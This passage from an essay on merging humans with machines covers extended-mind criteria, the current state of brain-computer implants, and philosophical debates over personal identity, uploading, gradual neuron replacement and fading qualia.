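5. Scan and copy: a machine records the organisation of her brain in full detail, and a computer then runs it. The scan may or may not destroy the original.
6. The joined brain: her living brain constantly exchanges signals with an artificial system that is vastly larger.

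For most users, the assistant is a tool. It could be an extension of the woman's mind if Clark and Chalmers are right and it passes their tests. She always has it with her and can easily get answers from it. Whether she automatically accepts them depends on her. An awkward result of this test is that the less critical she is of the assistant, the stronger the case that it is part of her mind. Most of its answers fail the fourth test because she has never seen them before. Clark and Chalmers thought in 1998 that the internet would probably fail on several counts for most people. An assistant that stored her notes and appointments would be much closer to Otto's notebook.

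If the assistant did count as part of her mind, the company that runs it could change her beliefs. Otto's twin has a different belief from Otto because the address in his notebook is different. Similarly, an overnight update that changed what the assistant would tell her about her own plans might change some of her beliefs while she slept. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, but they don't give a definite answer. The fourth test would rule out such a belief, which is a good reason to keep that test.

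Language models raise a similar question about machines. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, connected a GPT model to a database of 58 of Andy Clark's publications, about 980,000 words in total. When someone asks a question, a program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's prompt. This system, called "Digital Andy", can answer questions about Clark's philosophy without further training, much as Otto can find a museum whose location he doesn't remember. But Smart and colleagues conclude that it isn't an extended cognitive system. One difference is that Otto decides when to open his notebook, while a separate program does Digital Andy's searches.

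The cursor implant is a tool, even though it is inside the skull. It does the job of a hand on a mouse. The woman decides where the cursor should go, and the implant only moves it there. The device would be a better candidate for an extension of her mind if it also stored information or solved problems for her.

The memory chip is a replacement, and probably also part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers say that if people could plug a memory module into the brain, its processes would be just as cognitive as if they had been there all along. Adams and Aizawa would ask whether the chip worked the way a hippocampus does, but whether or not it is part of her mind, she has not fused with anyone.

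Gradual replacement extends the same relation until no part of the original brain remains to use the new parts, which makes it a harder case than the memory chip.

Unlike the other methods, scan and copy does not join a person to a machine. If the scan left the woman unharmed and the copy were conscious, the process would have produced a second subject rather than merging her with a machine. People who expect to survive it, however, think of it as replacing the whole brain at once.

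The joined brain could involve extension or fusion, depending on whether the artificial system is a subject. Even if it isn't, the usual picture of extension may not fit. Andy Clark has described extended thinking as centred on the organism, whose brain is currently the most active element. In the joined brain, the artificial system would be far more active, so someone hoping to make a superintelligence part of herself might instead become a small part of it. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* questions whether a human always has to be at the centre, and describes a possible "human-extended machine cognition" in which people extend the thinking of a machine. In lectures in Lisbon in 2024, Schneider argued that many humans are already becoming nodes in a global brain network.

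### How far the technology has come

In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the brain-computer interface company that Elon Musk founded in 2016. A surgeon removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. The electrodes pick up electrical signals from nearby neurons, and the implant sends the data wirelessly to a computer. Before the surgery, he used a stick in his mouth to tap a screen.

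Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, reported in November that about 26 people were using Neuralink's device, up from seven the year before. All have severe disabilities and are taking part in tests. Synchron had implanted its device, which doesn't require opening the skull, in 15 people. Two other American companies, Paradromics and Precision Neuroscience, are working to restore speech and help people with paralysis. Chad Bouton, who runs a company that makes a wearable device for stroke patients, told Forlini that US regulators might clear an implant in the next three or four years.

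Forlini says that no brain implants are on the US market yet. In May, NDTV's *Why Brain Implants Are More Than A Sci-Fi Fantasy* reported that a few companies had approval for commercial use beyond trials, but only for limited applications. The two accounts may cover different countries or different kinds of device. For decades, doctors have used deep brain stimulation, which delivers electrical pulses to reduce tremors, but NDTV notes that people generally treat it as a separate and less sophisticated technology.

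Fewer than 200 people worldwide have received a brain-computer interface, according to Reporter.gr's *Οι επενδυτές στρέφονται μαζικά στα εγκεφαλικά εμφυτεύματα που διαβάζουν τη σκέψη*, a Greek summary of a *Financial Times* report. Some of them had one only briefly. Jasaun Knight, for example, received Precision's device during surgery for brain cancer, in a trial that lasted a few days. He compared moving a cursor with his thoughts to telekinesis. Even so, investors put over a billion dollars into brain-computer interface companies in 2026, compared with 1.56 billion in the previous four years combined.

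Healthy people are unlikely to want brain surgery, so some companies hope to avoid it. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes Subsense, which wants people to inhale nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would use the particles to read from neurons or stimulate them. Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice, but the cap it showed in September was a non-working mock-up. Kurzweil, who became an adviser to the company, said the ultimate aim is to merge the smartphone with the brain. A smartphone isn't a subject, so this would at most be extension. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, also works in this field, but no existing device can merge a person with a machine.

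Scalp devices are safer than implants, but the skull weakens the signals. According to Reporter.gr, they aren't yet sensitive enough to turn thoughts into reliable commands. Large scanners do better. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues reported in *Nature Neuroscience* that they had used MRI scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were hearing or imagining. The researchers first had to scan each participant for about 16 hours to train a decoder on that person's brain, and participants could stop it from working by thinking about something else. The method gets information out of a brain but doesn't add to what the brain can do.

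The memory chip is partly feasible. Turner and Schneider mention that Theodore Berger's laboratory has worked on an artificial hippocampus for people with severe memory problems. In 2018, Robert Hampson, Berger and colleagues published results from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. The researchers recorded the patterns of brain activity that accompanied successful remembering, then stimulated the patients' brains with similar patterns. Scores on memory tests improved by roughly 35 per cent. But the device was helping a living hippocampus to store memories, and a chip that replaced the hippocampus would have to store them without that support.

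Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, expects later implants to be more involved in a person's thinking. He told Forlini that one might detect what someone was hungry for before she knew it herself, and perhaps order it. Unlike the cursor implant, such an implant would make some of her decisions. It is doubtful that this would make it part of her mind, because she would have had no chance to accept or reject the result.

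No existing device comes close to gradual replacement, scan and copy, or the joined brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Replacing them all within the five years allowed by Turner and Schneider's imaginary shop would mean replacing about 550 every second, and each new device would have to take over the old cell's connections. A scan would have to capture the same neurons and connections in enough detail for a computer to reproduce what they do. For the joined brain, Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes, while roughly 200,000 times as many fibres connect the two halves of an ordinary brain. Even a bridge of living tissue seems to have left the Hogan twins as two people.

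## Whether the person who merges survives

Merging with a machine can save a woman's life only if she still exists afterwards. The more radical methods could instead produce a different person who remembers the woman's childhood, answers to her name and sincerely says that the procedure worked. Whether machines can be conscious is a separate question, so assume here that they can and that whoever wakes up is a conscious person. Whether that person is the same woman depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and philosophers have defended several accounts of that.

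### Six accounts of personal identity

The psychological continuity view goes back to John Locke, who thought that memory makes someone the same person over time. Hughes (2013) explains in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity* that Locke wanted God to be able to judge people at the Resurrection even if their new bodies contained none of the old matter. Later versions add intentions, beliefs and character to memory, and require only that these form overlapping chains. On these versions, a woman of eighty who remembers nothing from when she was ten can still be the same person, because she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being ten.

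Turner and Schneider also describe a narrative version, in which a person needs a story that ties her life together. Lifelogs, devices that photograph someone's day and edit the pictures into a sequence, could strengthen psychological continuity by restoring memories she would have lost. But if she has to put the story together herself, leaving that to a device might weaken her identity.

Patternism is a computational form of the psychological view. It holds that a person is a pattern of information processing and survives wherever the pattern does, whether in neurons or silicon.

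Two other accounts tie a person to her body. Brain-based materialism holds that she can't exist without her living brain, and animalism holds that she is a biological organism. If a surgeon moved her brain into another body, she would go with it on the first view but stay behind on the second, because the organism would have lost an organ, much as it might lose a kidney.

The philosopher Eric Olson is the best-known defender of animalism. *An Argument for Animalism* (Olson, 2003) starts from the fact that a human animal is sitting in your chair. It has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If you were something other than the animal, two thinkers in the chair would be having the same thoughts, and you couldn't tell which one you were. It is simpler to conclude that you are the animal.

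On the soul view, a person is or has something immaterial, which stays the same whatever happens to her body and character. On the no-self view, nothing stays the same. David Hume found only a rapid succession of perceptions when he looked for a self, and the Buddha taught something similar. Hughes, a transhumanist, also thinks the self is an illusion.

| Account | Assistant or cursor implant | Memory chip | Gradual replacement | Scan and copy | Joined brain |
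|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | She survives | Survives if her memories and character carry over | Survives | Survives, on the usual version only if she has one successor | Survives if her psychology changes gradually enough |
| Patternism | Survives | Survives if the chip computes what her hippocampus did | Survives | The copy is her, even if the original is unharmed | Survives if her pattern persists inside the larger system |
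| Brain-based materialism | Survives | Survives, since most of her brain remains | Dies at some stage | Dies if the scan destroys her brain, and otherwise stays where she was | Survives while her brain does |
| Animalism | Survives | Survives | Unclear if the rest of her body stays alive | Dies if the scan kills her, and otherwise stays where she was | Survives while her body does |
| Soul view | Presumably survives | Presumably survives | Survives if her soul stays | Survives if her soul moves to the copy | Survives if her soul stays |
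| No-self view | There is no self to survive | As before | As before | As before | As before |

On nearly every account, a person survives using the assistant or the cursor implant, because neither takes anything away. Animalism has trouble with gradual replacement. An animal can survive with an artificial hip, so perhaps it can survive with an artificial brain. But the brain controls breathing and helps regulate the rest of the body, and it is hard to say whether a body run by a machine is still the same living organism. If the process ended with her mind on a distant computer, an animalist would say she had never left her body.

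Philosophers are divided on personal identity. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 per cent favoured a psychological view, 17 per cent a biological view, and 12 per cent the view that identity is a further fact beyond both. Asked whether someone would survive a machine that destroyed her and rebuilt her from new matter, 38 per cent said she would survive and 31 per cent said she would die. When the organisers asked about uploading in 2020, about twice as many respondents chose death as survival.

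### Patternism and the man in the scanner

Kurzweil's case for patternism starts from the fact that our bodies constantly replace their matter. He says even neurons replace all their molecules within a month, and concludes that he can't be any particular set of particles. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern can last for years even though the water changes every millisecond.

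He overstates how much matter we lose. In 2005, Kirsty Spalding, Jonas Frisén and colleagues used carbon dating to show that the DNA in neurons from people's cerebral cortex was about as old as the people were. But even if every atom changed, it wouldn't follow that a person is a pattern. Horses also exchange matter with their surroundings, and few people conclude from this that a horse is a pattern that could be sent by radio.

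Susan Schneider tests patternism against Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour that could kill him at any moment. He pays a company to copy the configuration of his brain into an android, which will take over his legal identity and possessions while the original Jake lives out his days in a moon colony. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but when the doctor tells him he can come out, he realises he is still the man with the tumour.

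The procedure worked as the company had planned. The android has Jake's pattern, so according to patternism it is Jake. But the man in the scanner has the same pattern, so he is Jake too. The android and the man would then be the same person, which can't be right, because only one of them is about to go to the moon. So having Jake's pattern is not enough to be Jake.

Defenders of the psychological view usually reply that continuity preserves a person only when it doesn't branch. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, shows that this reply has strange consequences. Jake's continuity has branched, so neither the man nor the android would be him, and a harmless scan would have ended his life. For all you know, Martians are copying your brain right now. If they are, the reply implies that you are about to cease to exist and that someone else will take your place without noticing any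 change.

One can avoid this by saying that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to her. Jake would then be the man in the scanner if that man lived, and the android if the scan destroyed him. This gives more sensible answers, but it makes whether the android is Jake depend on what happened to another body in another room. Chalmers notes that some people will not accept that survival can depend on something so external.

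Schneider's own solution is to require continuity in space and time as well as the same pattern. When you go to fetch the post, for example, you pass through the places in between. The man in the scanner followed a continuous path through Jake's life and on to the moon. The android could be Jake only if Jake had lived for decades in one body and then jumped instantly to another place. Schneider concludes that the man on the moon is Jake and the android is an impostor that doesn't know it is one.

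This requirement rules out scan and copy even when the scan destroys the original. Killing Jake would remove the android's rival but wouldn't give the android the path it lacks. Gradual replacement satisfies the requirement because the woman's brain stays in her head while its parts change. But Schneider doesn't infer that gradual replacement is safe. She thinks a change of material raises its own problems, according to *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity* (Coseru, 2024).

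A continuous path may also be too weak a test of survival. Suppose a machine destroys a woman's brain and, at the same instant, puts a device with the same pattern in exactly the same place. Her path has no gap, but this still looks like scan and copy, because only the copied information connects the new brain to the old one.

### Programs and people

Olson gives an example that makes it hard to believe that copying the information in a person's brain could ever be enough to bring that person back. Suppose two philosophical societies have the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before he died in 1951. The British society wants a replica who can answer questions about his work, because its members think Wittgenstein himself has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein back, so that he can attract foreign visitors. Both would have to load the same information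 onto a computer in the same way. If that is enough to bring Wittgenstein back, the British can't get a mere replica, and there is no difference between a person and a perfect copy of him.

A patternist could accept this and say that a person can be in several places at once, as a novel can. Turner and Schneider object that a program, like an equation, is abstract and has no location in space or time, whereas people have locations, live through time and make things happen. Olson adds that patterns don't change. When people rearrange chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs stop forming one pattern and start forming another, and neither pattern changes. But a person changes whenever she falls asleep, so she can't be a pattern.

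The natural reply is that a person is a program as it runs on a particular machine, which is as concrete as the machine itself. Olson has no objection to this view, but he thinks it doesn't explain how anyone could move to a computer. *Moby-Dick* exists wherever there are copies of it, but printing another copy in Lisbon doesn't move yours there. In the same way, making a new instance of a person's pattern wouldn't move the old one. Goldwater similarly argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which the leading theories of identity assume it is not.

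Patternists seem to need a person to be abstract to explain how she could move from a brain to a computer, but concrete to explain how she thinks. This is a serious problem for scan and copy, but gradual replacement doesn't depend on patternism. Someone could defend gradual replacement by saying that a person is a concrete thing that can survive the slow replacement of all its parts.

### Replacing a brain one piece at a time

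In the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, sailors replace a ship's planks one by one until none of the original wood is left. Most people say it is still the same ship, but that an exact duplicate built from scratch would be a different one.

Chalmers makes a similar case for people. In his example, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, using silicon circuits that do the same job. Replacing 1 per cent seems unlikely to kill him in any month. If the person after each step is the same as the person before it, then the person at the end is Dave. Anyone who thinks that one of the steps kills him can consider replacing one neuron at a time instead. If losing one neuron could be fatal, the ordinary death of our brain cells might be killing us without anyone noticing.

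Chalmers adds that Dave could stay awake throughout. His consciousness would then continue from moment to moment, forming a single stream from beginning to end. Chalmers considers this an extremely strong basis for saying that Dave survives.

In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) replies to Chalmers with an example. Weir thinks he could survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive fairly common head injuries, but he obviously couldn't survive having all of it replaced by Lego. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego, do the same work as the neurons they replace. Weir says this difference matters only if we assume that doing the same work preserves the person, which is what Chalmers has to prove.

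Weir is right that replacing a brain in small steps isn't enough to ensure that the person survives. But a Lego brain would be fatal because at some point the person would stop thinking. If silicon can be conscious, nothing like that happens to Dave, so a critic has to say what he loses. A brain-based materialist can answer that he loses the living tissue he was made of. The argument gives that materialist little reason to change her mind, but it should be somewhat persuasive to people who haven't already decided that the tissue matters.

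Weir also reports two objections from Joseph Corabi and Schneider. The first is that although Chalmers says Dave's friends and family would be convinced that he had survived, a replica they couldn't tell from him would convince them just as well. The second is that although someone would be conscious at every moment, it might be Dave at the start and someone else by the end. Calling this a single stream of consciousness assumes that it is the same person throughout.

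Olson points out that gradual replacement largely avoids the duplication problem, because it is much harder to end up with two candidates. But it could still happen. Thomas Hobbes imagined someone keeping the old planks from the ship of Theseus and reassembling them into a second ship. If a surgeon saved Dave's neurons and rebuilt a living brain from them, that brain would have all the original matter, and the silicon one would have the unbroken history. Both people would say they were Dave. Anyone who denies that Jake is the android because there are two candidates would have to worry about this case too.

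### Whether speed could matter

If Dave can survive replacement over 100 months, he could presumably survive it over an afternoon, since speed alone seems a poor reason to call one procedure survival and the other death. Chalmers imagines shortening the process to minutes, then to seconds, and finally replacing the whole brain at once. Wiley and Koene (2015) argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy are metaphysically equivalent, so anyone who accepts the gradual method should accept the other.

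If gradual replacement and scan and copy are equivalent, a pessimist who is sure that scan and copy kills people could just as well conclude that gradual replacement kills them too, only slowly. Chalmers admits that he has good arguments on both sides and that they can't all be sound.

However, in gradual replacement, each new part works alongside the old parts before they go, and this difference between the methods does not depend on speed. Similarly, if a committee replaces one of its twelve members every month, the newcomers learn from the others, and after a year it is the same committee with entirely new members. If all twelve instead resigned and twelve strangers took over with a copy of the minutes, it would be natural to call this a new committee that had the old one's records. The first method could take less than a year, as long as old and new members still overlapped.

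Olson's account of material things supports this. He argues that a material thing can change all its matter gradually but not all at once, which is why someone can renew a ship but can't send one by telegraph. If Dave's surgeons replaced 1 per cent of his brain every ten seconds, the operation would take about seventeen minutes, and each circuit would have time to exchange signals with the remaining neurons. Instant replacement would leave no time for that, however carefully they copied the pattern.

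Coseru's suggestion that organisms are processes rather than things fits well with this. A fire burning along a log remains the same fire even when all its fuel has changed, but lighting a candle from it starts a new one. Coseru thinks, however, that biological intelligence involves the ability to generate, organise and regulate itself, and he doubts that machines could have this ability. On his view, the silicon parts might not keep the same process going.

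Overlap also comes in degrees. Surgeons could replace Dave's brain in a hundred pieces, in ten, or in two halves. Replacing it in one piece seems to be scan and copy, and replacing it neuron by neuron seems much more like growth or repair, but there is no definite point at which one becomes the other. Derek Parfit argued that personal identity doesn't need a sharp boundary, and if he is right, the lack of one here is not a problem.

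### Parfit's Combined Spectrum

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a range of operations. At one end, surgeons do nothing, and he wakes up as usual. In the next case, they replace a few of his cells with cells modelled on those of Greta Garbo at the age of thirty, so the person who wakes up is slightly more like her. Further along, they replace more cells, and the person has fewer of Parfit's memories and features and more of Garbo's. At the far end, they destroy his body and build a duplicate of Garbo out of new matter. Parfit calls this the Combined Spectrum because both the body and the psychology change.

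Parfit is the person at the near end but not the person at the far end. He finds it very hard to believe that there is a sharp line somewhere between them, where replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death. The people on either side of the line would be almost exactly alike, and nobody could ever find out where it was. He concludes that in the middle cases there is no definite answer to whether the person is him, even if we know everything about the cells and the memories. Similarly, historians can know all about the Norman Conquest without there being a definite answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066.

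The Combined Spectrum also gives a reason for caution about Chalmers's argument. If we reasoned that no small step could turn Parfit into someone else, we would have to conclude that he would survive as a duplicate of Garbo. The argument is stronger in Dave's case because his psychology stays the same throughout. But people want to merge with machines to change their psychology. A customer who bought the imaginary Merge bundle would get new abilities as well as new hardware, and would probably come to want and believe different things. Her case would be closer to those in Parfit's spectrum than to Dave's.

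Transhumanists disagree about how much of a person's psychology has to stay the same for that person to survive. Hughes reports that Max More, who wrote his doctoral thesis on Parfit, thinks values matter more than memories, and that people who strongly value transforming themselves can change more without ceasing to exist. Oddly, this implies that if two women had exactly the same enhancements, the one who welcomed change might survive while the one who dreaded it died. Mark Walker instead recommends that people become posthuman through many small steps. Each stage would then be similar to the one before it, but after enough steps a person might have little in common with the first stage.

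Parfit thought we should mind this less than we do, because identity isn't what matters. Suppose a machine moves a woman's psychology to one computer, and this is as good as ordinary survival. Now suppose it also moves her psychology to a second computer. The two uploads can't both be her, and neither has a better claim than the other, so it seems that neither is her. If identity were what mattered, the second upload would turn a success into something as bad as death. Parfit asks, "how can a double success be a failure?" He answers that it can't, and that what we have reason to care about is psychological continuity, which both uploads have with her.

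On this view, someone considering merging should worry less about whether the result will be her than about how much of her memory, character and plans it will preserve. Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, raises the related question of whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it couldn't move us to a computer.

### The dilemma for transhumanists

Weir thinks Parfit's arguments undermine the usual case for becoming posthuman. Proponents claim that we should want to become posthuman because we would escape death and enjoy a much better life. They also claim that it is possible because a person is just a set of continuities or patterns that the technology can preserve. Weir argues that each claim relies on a view of identity that is inconsistent with the other.

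On what he calls the intuitive view, identity is a further fact beyond a person's physical and psychological characteristics, and it is all or nothing. If surgeons were about to replace half your brain with silicon, you would want to know whether you would be the one who woke up, and it would seem that there had to be an answer. On the other view, Parfit's revisionary view, survival is nothing more than continuity, and the question may have no answer. If Parfit is right that survival matters greatly only on the intuitive view, then transhumanists appeal to the intuitive view to make us want to be posthuman and to the revisionary view to persuade us that we can be.

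A transhumanist might accept the revisionary view but deny that it makes survival unimportant. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes but doesn't care whether things have six square faces. When he learns what a cube is, he should start to value having six square faces rather than stop loving cubes. Similarly, someone who learns that survival is continuity should value continuity as much as she valued survival.

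Weir answers with a different analogy. If you treasure an amethyst because you believe it magically prevents drunkenness, and then discover it is ordinary violet quartz, you could reasonably care about it less. Which analogy fits depends on why people want to survive. Someone who wants to survive because she thinks she has an indivisible self that will enjoy the future is like the owner of the amethyst. But people also want to finish their work, keep their promises and watch their grandchildren grow up, and much of that could still be worth having if survival were only continuity. Parfit's view therefore removes some of the reasons for wanting to survive, but probably not all of them.

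Mark Johnston also thinks identity normally matters, but he allows that in bizarre cases, such as double uploading, we can reasonably extend our concern to people who aren't us. Weir replies that this is little use to transhumanists, because they plan to bring about those bizarre cases. His reply is strongest against people who want backup copies of themselves. Someone who chose gradual replacement and never made a copy might be able to use Johnston's view.

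David Lewis tried to reconcile identity with continuity by treating a person as a series of stages. Two people can share their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. If a woman's psychology ends up on two computers, Lewis says there were two people all along and both survive. If somebody then destroys the second computer, one of the two people dies, even though someone psychologically continuous with her lives on in the first. That is enough if she wanted only continuity, but not if she wanted to live on herself. Lewis conceded that, on his theory, she can't rationally want to live on herself in such a case.

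The other option is to accept the intuitive view, on which survival plainly matters, and find another reason to think people would survive uploading. Chalmers's argument for gradual replacement might supply one, because it doesn't assume that identity is continuity. But on the intuitive view, the circuits could preserve everything observable about Dave without preserving Dave himself. Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligence could tell us which methods are safe. Weir doubts it, because we lack evidence about where souls go, and more computing power wouldn't provide any. He notes that transhumanists have to rely on engineering for their survival, whereas religious believers who hope for an afterlife can rely on God.

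Transhumanists could also stop promising personal survival. Nick Bostrom has written that we might be satisfied if some parts of us flourish, even if we no longer count as the same person. Weir says this would sacrifice much of what makes transhumanism attractive, including its claim that death is a great tragedy. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", for example, is signed by the reader's possible future self. Weir sees no appeal in leaving behind digital replicas that aren't him, and would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. Hughes would accept the loss, since he never believed in a lasting self. He thinks longer lives and altered minds will eventually push societies to adopt laws that don't assume one.

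Weir shows that transhumanists can't consistently use both views, but the revisionary side of his dilemma proves less than it seems to. If the revisionary view is true, it also applies to ordinary life. The person who wakes up in your bed tomorrow will be you only because they are continuous with you, yet you would probably still take medicine tonight to make sure they wake up. If continuity is a good enough reason to take the medicine, it could also be a good enough reason to replace a failing brain, if the replacement preserved as much continuity. A transhumanist who says this must give up the idea that death is as bad as most people think, but so must everyone else who accepts Parfit's view.

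His point about radical enhancement still holds despite this reply. If continuity is what matters, the more an enhancement changes someone's memories, character and aims, the less reason she has to want it for her own sake. If the intuitive view is true, a large change has an unknown risk of replacing her with someone else. Either way, she has a reason to prefer modest enhancements.

### Choosing without knowing which account is true

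No experiment could easily settle which account is right. Turner and Schneider point out that a conscious upload would have the woman's memories and would probably believe it was her, even if it wasn't. Its testimony could therefore be the same whether she survived the operation or died. They recommend "metaphysical humility" and want regulators to make sure customers hear about the dispute before buying an enhancement, as patients hear about a drug's side effects.

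They advise against replacing brain tissue if you suspect that the brain view may be true. A healthy woman who gives that view a 30 per cent chance should think that complete gradual replacement has at least a 30 per cent chance of killing her, which is an enormous risk to take for a better memory. Chalmers, who is more sympathetic to the psychological view, is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement. He says he would happily choose it over continuing in an increasingly slow biological body, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

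Someone who is dying has much less to lose. If Jake's tumour were about to kill him and a destructive scan were the only alternative, even a small chance of surviving the scan might be worth taking. He would lose little from a scan that left him unharmed, but he could expect to still have the tumour when he got up from the scanner.

Turner and Schneider think the safest enhancements would add to an intact brain and preserve psychological continuity. This favours biological treatments, and devices that supplement brain tissue without replacing it. But they warn that even additions could be fatal if they changed a person too much. Changes small enough to be safe might be far too small for people who hope to keep up with a superintelligence by merging.

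## Whether consciousness survives the replacement of neurons

Even if a person survives as long as her memories and character do, she has a reason to hesitate before letting surgeons replace her brain with chips. The person who woke up might have both and say she felt fine, yet have no conscious experience. Philosophers call such a being a zombie. Schneider warns in Nautilus that if AI can't be conscious, replacing the brain areas responsible for consciousness with microchips would end your life as a conscious being.

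A conscious copy of a person might not be that person, so consciousness and survival are separate conditions. It could be very hard to tell that a procedure had failed to preserve consciousness, because a customer who became a zombie, behaving as before but without conscious experience, would still recommend it to others.

### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts. Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that they depend on a system's functional organisation and not on what the system is made of. Functional organisation is what parts the system has, what states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs from outside. If he is right, anything that matches your brain's organisation in enough detail has the same experiences as you.

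He begins by assuming the opposite, that a robot with silicon chips organised exactly like the neurons in his brain experiences nothing. Replacing his neurons with chips one at a time gives a series of cases between him and the robot. Every chip takes in the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron it replaces and sends out the same ones. The organisation never changes, so everyone in the series behaves in the same way.

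Experience has to disappear somewhere along the series. If it disappeared all at once, replacing one neuron would switch off all experience, and putting the neuron back would switch it on again. Chalmers finds this very implausible because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.

The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his throbbing headache, but he experiences only a pale pink, a distant rumble and a mild twinge. He isn't lying, and he reasons as well as anyone, but he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing and can't discover his mistake. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that rational, conscious beings can judge their own experiences fairly well. If so, Joe's experience hasn't faded,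 and the robot is conscious too.

Some people who go blind after brain damage insist that they can still see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is not. But in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth relays the philosopher Ned Block's objection that Chalmers's argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on living tissue, replacing the tissue would affect Joe's experience, however odd the result might seem.

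It is also unclear why we should trust Joe's judgement. All our evidence that rational people judge their experiences well comes from people whose brains are made of neurons. Someone who dismisses the robot's reports because chips produce them has little reason to trust Joe's, since chips help produce those too. Chalmers calls his case a plausibility argument rather than a proof, which seems right. It shows that anyone who denies that the robot is conscious has to accept that a clear-headed person could be badly wrong about his own mind, and someone who already thinks neurons are special might accept that.

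### Dancing qualia

Even if the chips preserved consciousness, they might change what it was like. A woman could see blue where she used to see red, and go on calling it "red". Chalmers has another argument against this possibility.

Suppose that a person sees an apple as red, while their silicon duplicate sees it as blue. In a series of brains between the two, chips have replaced 10 per cent of the neurons, 20 per cent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes couldn't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least two successive brains must see the apple in noticeably different colours, even though they differ in only a tenth of their material.

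Now a surgeon builds the silicon version of that tenth and installs it in the first brain as a backup, with a switch. When someone flips the switch, the silicon takes over and the person looking at the apple experiences a different colour. Flipping it back restores the old colour. Yet he notices nothing, because his organisation is the same as it would have been without the switching. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case. He adds that if a change of material could alter our experiences without our noticing, this might be happening to us all the time, since the molecules in our brains are constantly changing.

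He limits the replacement to about a tenth of the brain because replacing half might create a new person, and it wouldn't be strange for a new person to notice no change.

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima say in *Let's Dance!* that this argument equivocates. A change in experience is different from an experience of change, and the two are easy to confuse. To notice that the apple has turned blue, you have to compare it with how it looked a moment ago, and the switch might affect that memory too. Seth makes the same distinction, citing research on people's failure to notice large changes in what they see. But people in such experiments are often distracted or interrupted, whereas Chalmers's subject is paying full attention to the apple. An unnoticed change seems possible in his case, but surprising.

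### Searle's version

In 1992 the philosopher John Searle described a grimmer version of the replacement story, which Chalmers quotes. As chips replace more of your brain, your experience shrinks while your behaviour stays the same. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your voice say, out of your control, "I see a red object in front of me." Eventually you experience nothing, and the doctors never find out.

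Unlike Joe, Searle's patient knows what is happening to her, so Searle doesn't have to say that a rational person is wrong about her own experience. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could account for these new thoughts. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would do if she were calmly looking at the object, and Searle is unlikely to want to attribute her panic to the chips. This reply is strong because, to resist it, Searle would have to say that replacing some neurons could give the others new thoughts without changing anything they do.

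Searle also considered whether the chips might gradually paralyse the patient. Although this possibility might still matter to the patient, Chalmers sets it aside because such chips would have failed to copy the brain's organisation, so his principle wouldn't apply to them.

### Whether a chip can do everything a neuron does

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that a chip can copy everything a neuron does that matters to how the brain works. Seth doubts this. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though some living things may not be. He doesn't think life has to be carbon-based, so he allows that people might one day build something conscious. But he thinks it would probably have to be much more like an organism than today's computers are.

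Neurons do more than exchange electrical pulses. Many also use nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes. The philosopher Rosa Cao, whom Seth cites, argues that silicon replacements would have to detect the gas in more places than is feasible. A 2023 study found that some of a neuron's pulses help protect it from damaging molecules that build up inside it. A chip wouldn't need this protection, but it would still have to send the same pulses at the same times, so it would have to imitate some effects of a neuron's metabolism.

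Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that differences like these would inevitably change how the brain works and how the person behaves. If so, the story about Joe is no longer persuasive. When people get drowsy, their experience fades and their behavior changes too, and nobody finds this paradoxical.

Chalmers replies that if silicon can't do what neurons do, silicon duplicates of brains can't exist, and his principle doesn't apply to silicon. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with laws of nature that allow only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness requires. So even if Chalmers is right about consciousness, a woman who replaced her brain with chips could still stop being conscious.

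Functionalists, who think that mental states depend on what a system does rather than what it is made of, can also reply that a chip may not need to copy a neuron perfectly. People stay conscious when they drink coffee, run a mild fever or lose some brain cells, so a chip that disturbed the brain less than a cup of coffee does would probably be good enough. Seth's examples show that such a chip would be much harder to build than the phrase "silicon neuron" suggests, but, as he accepts, they don't show that it is impossible.

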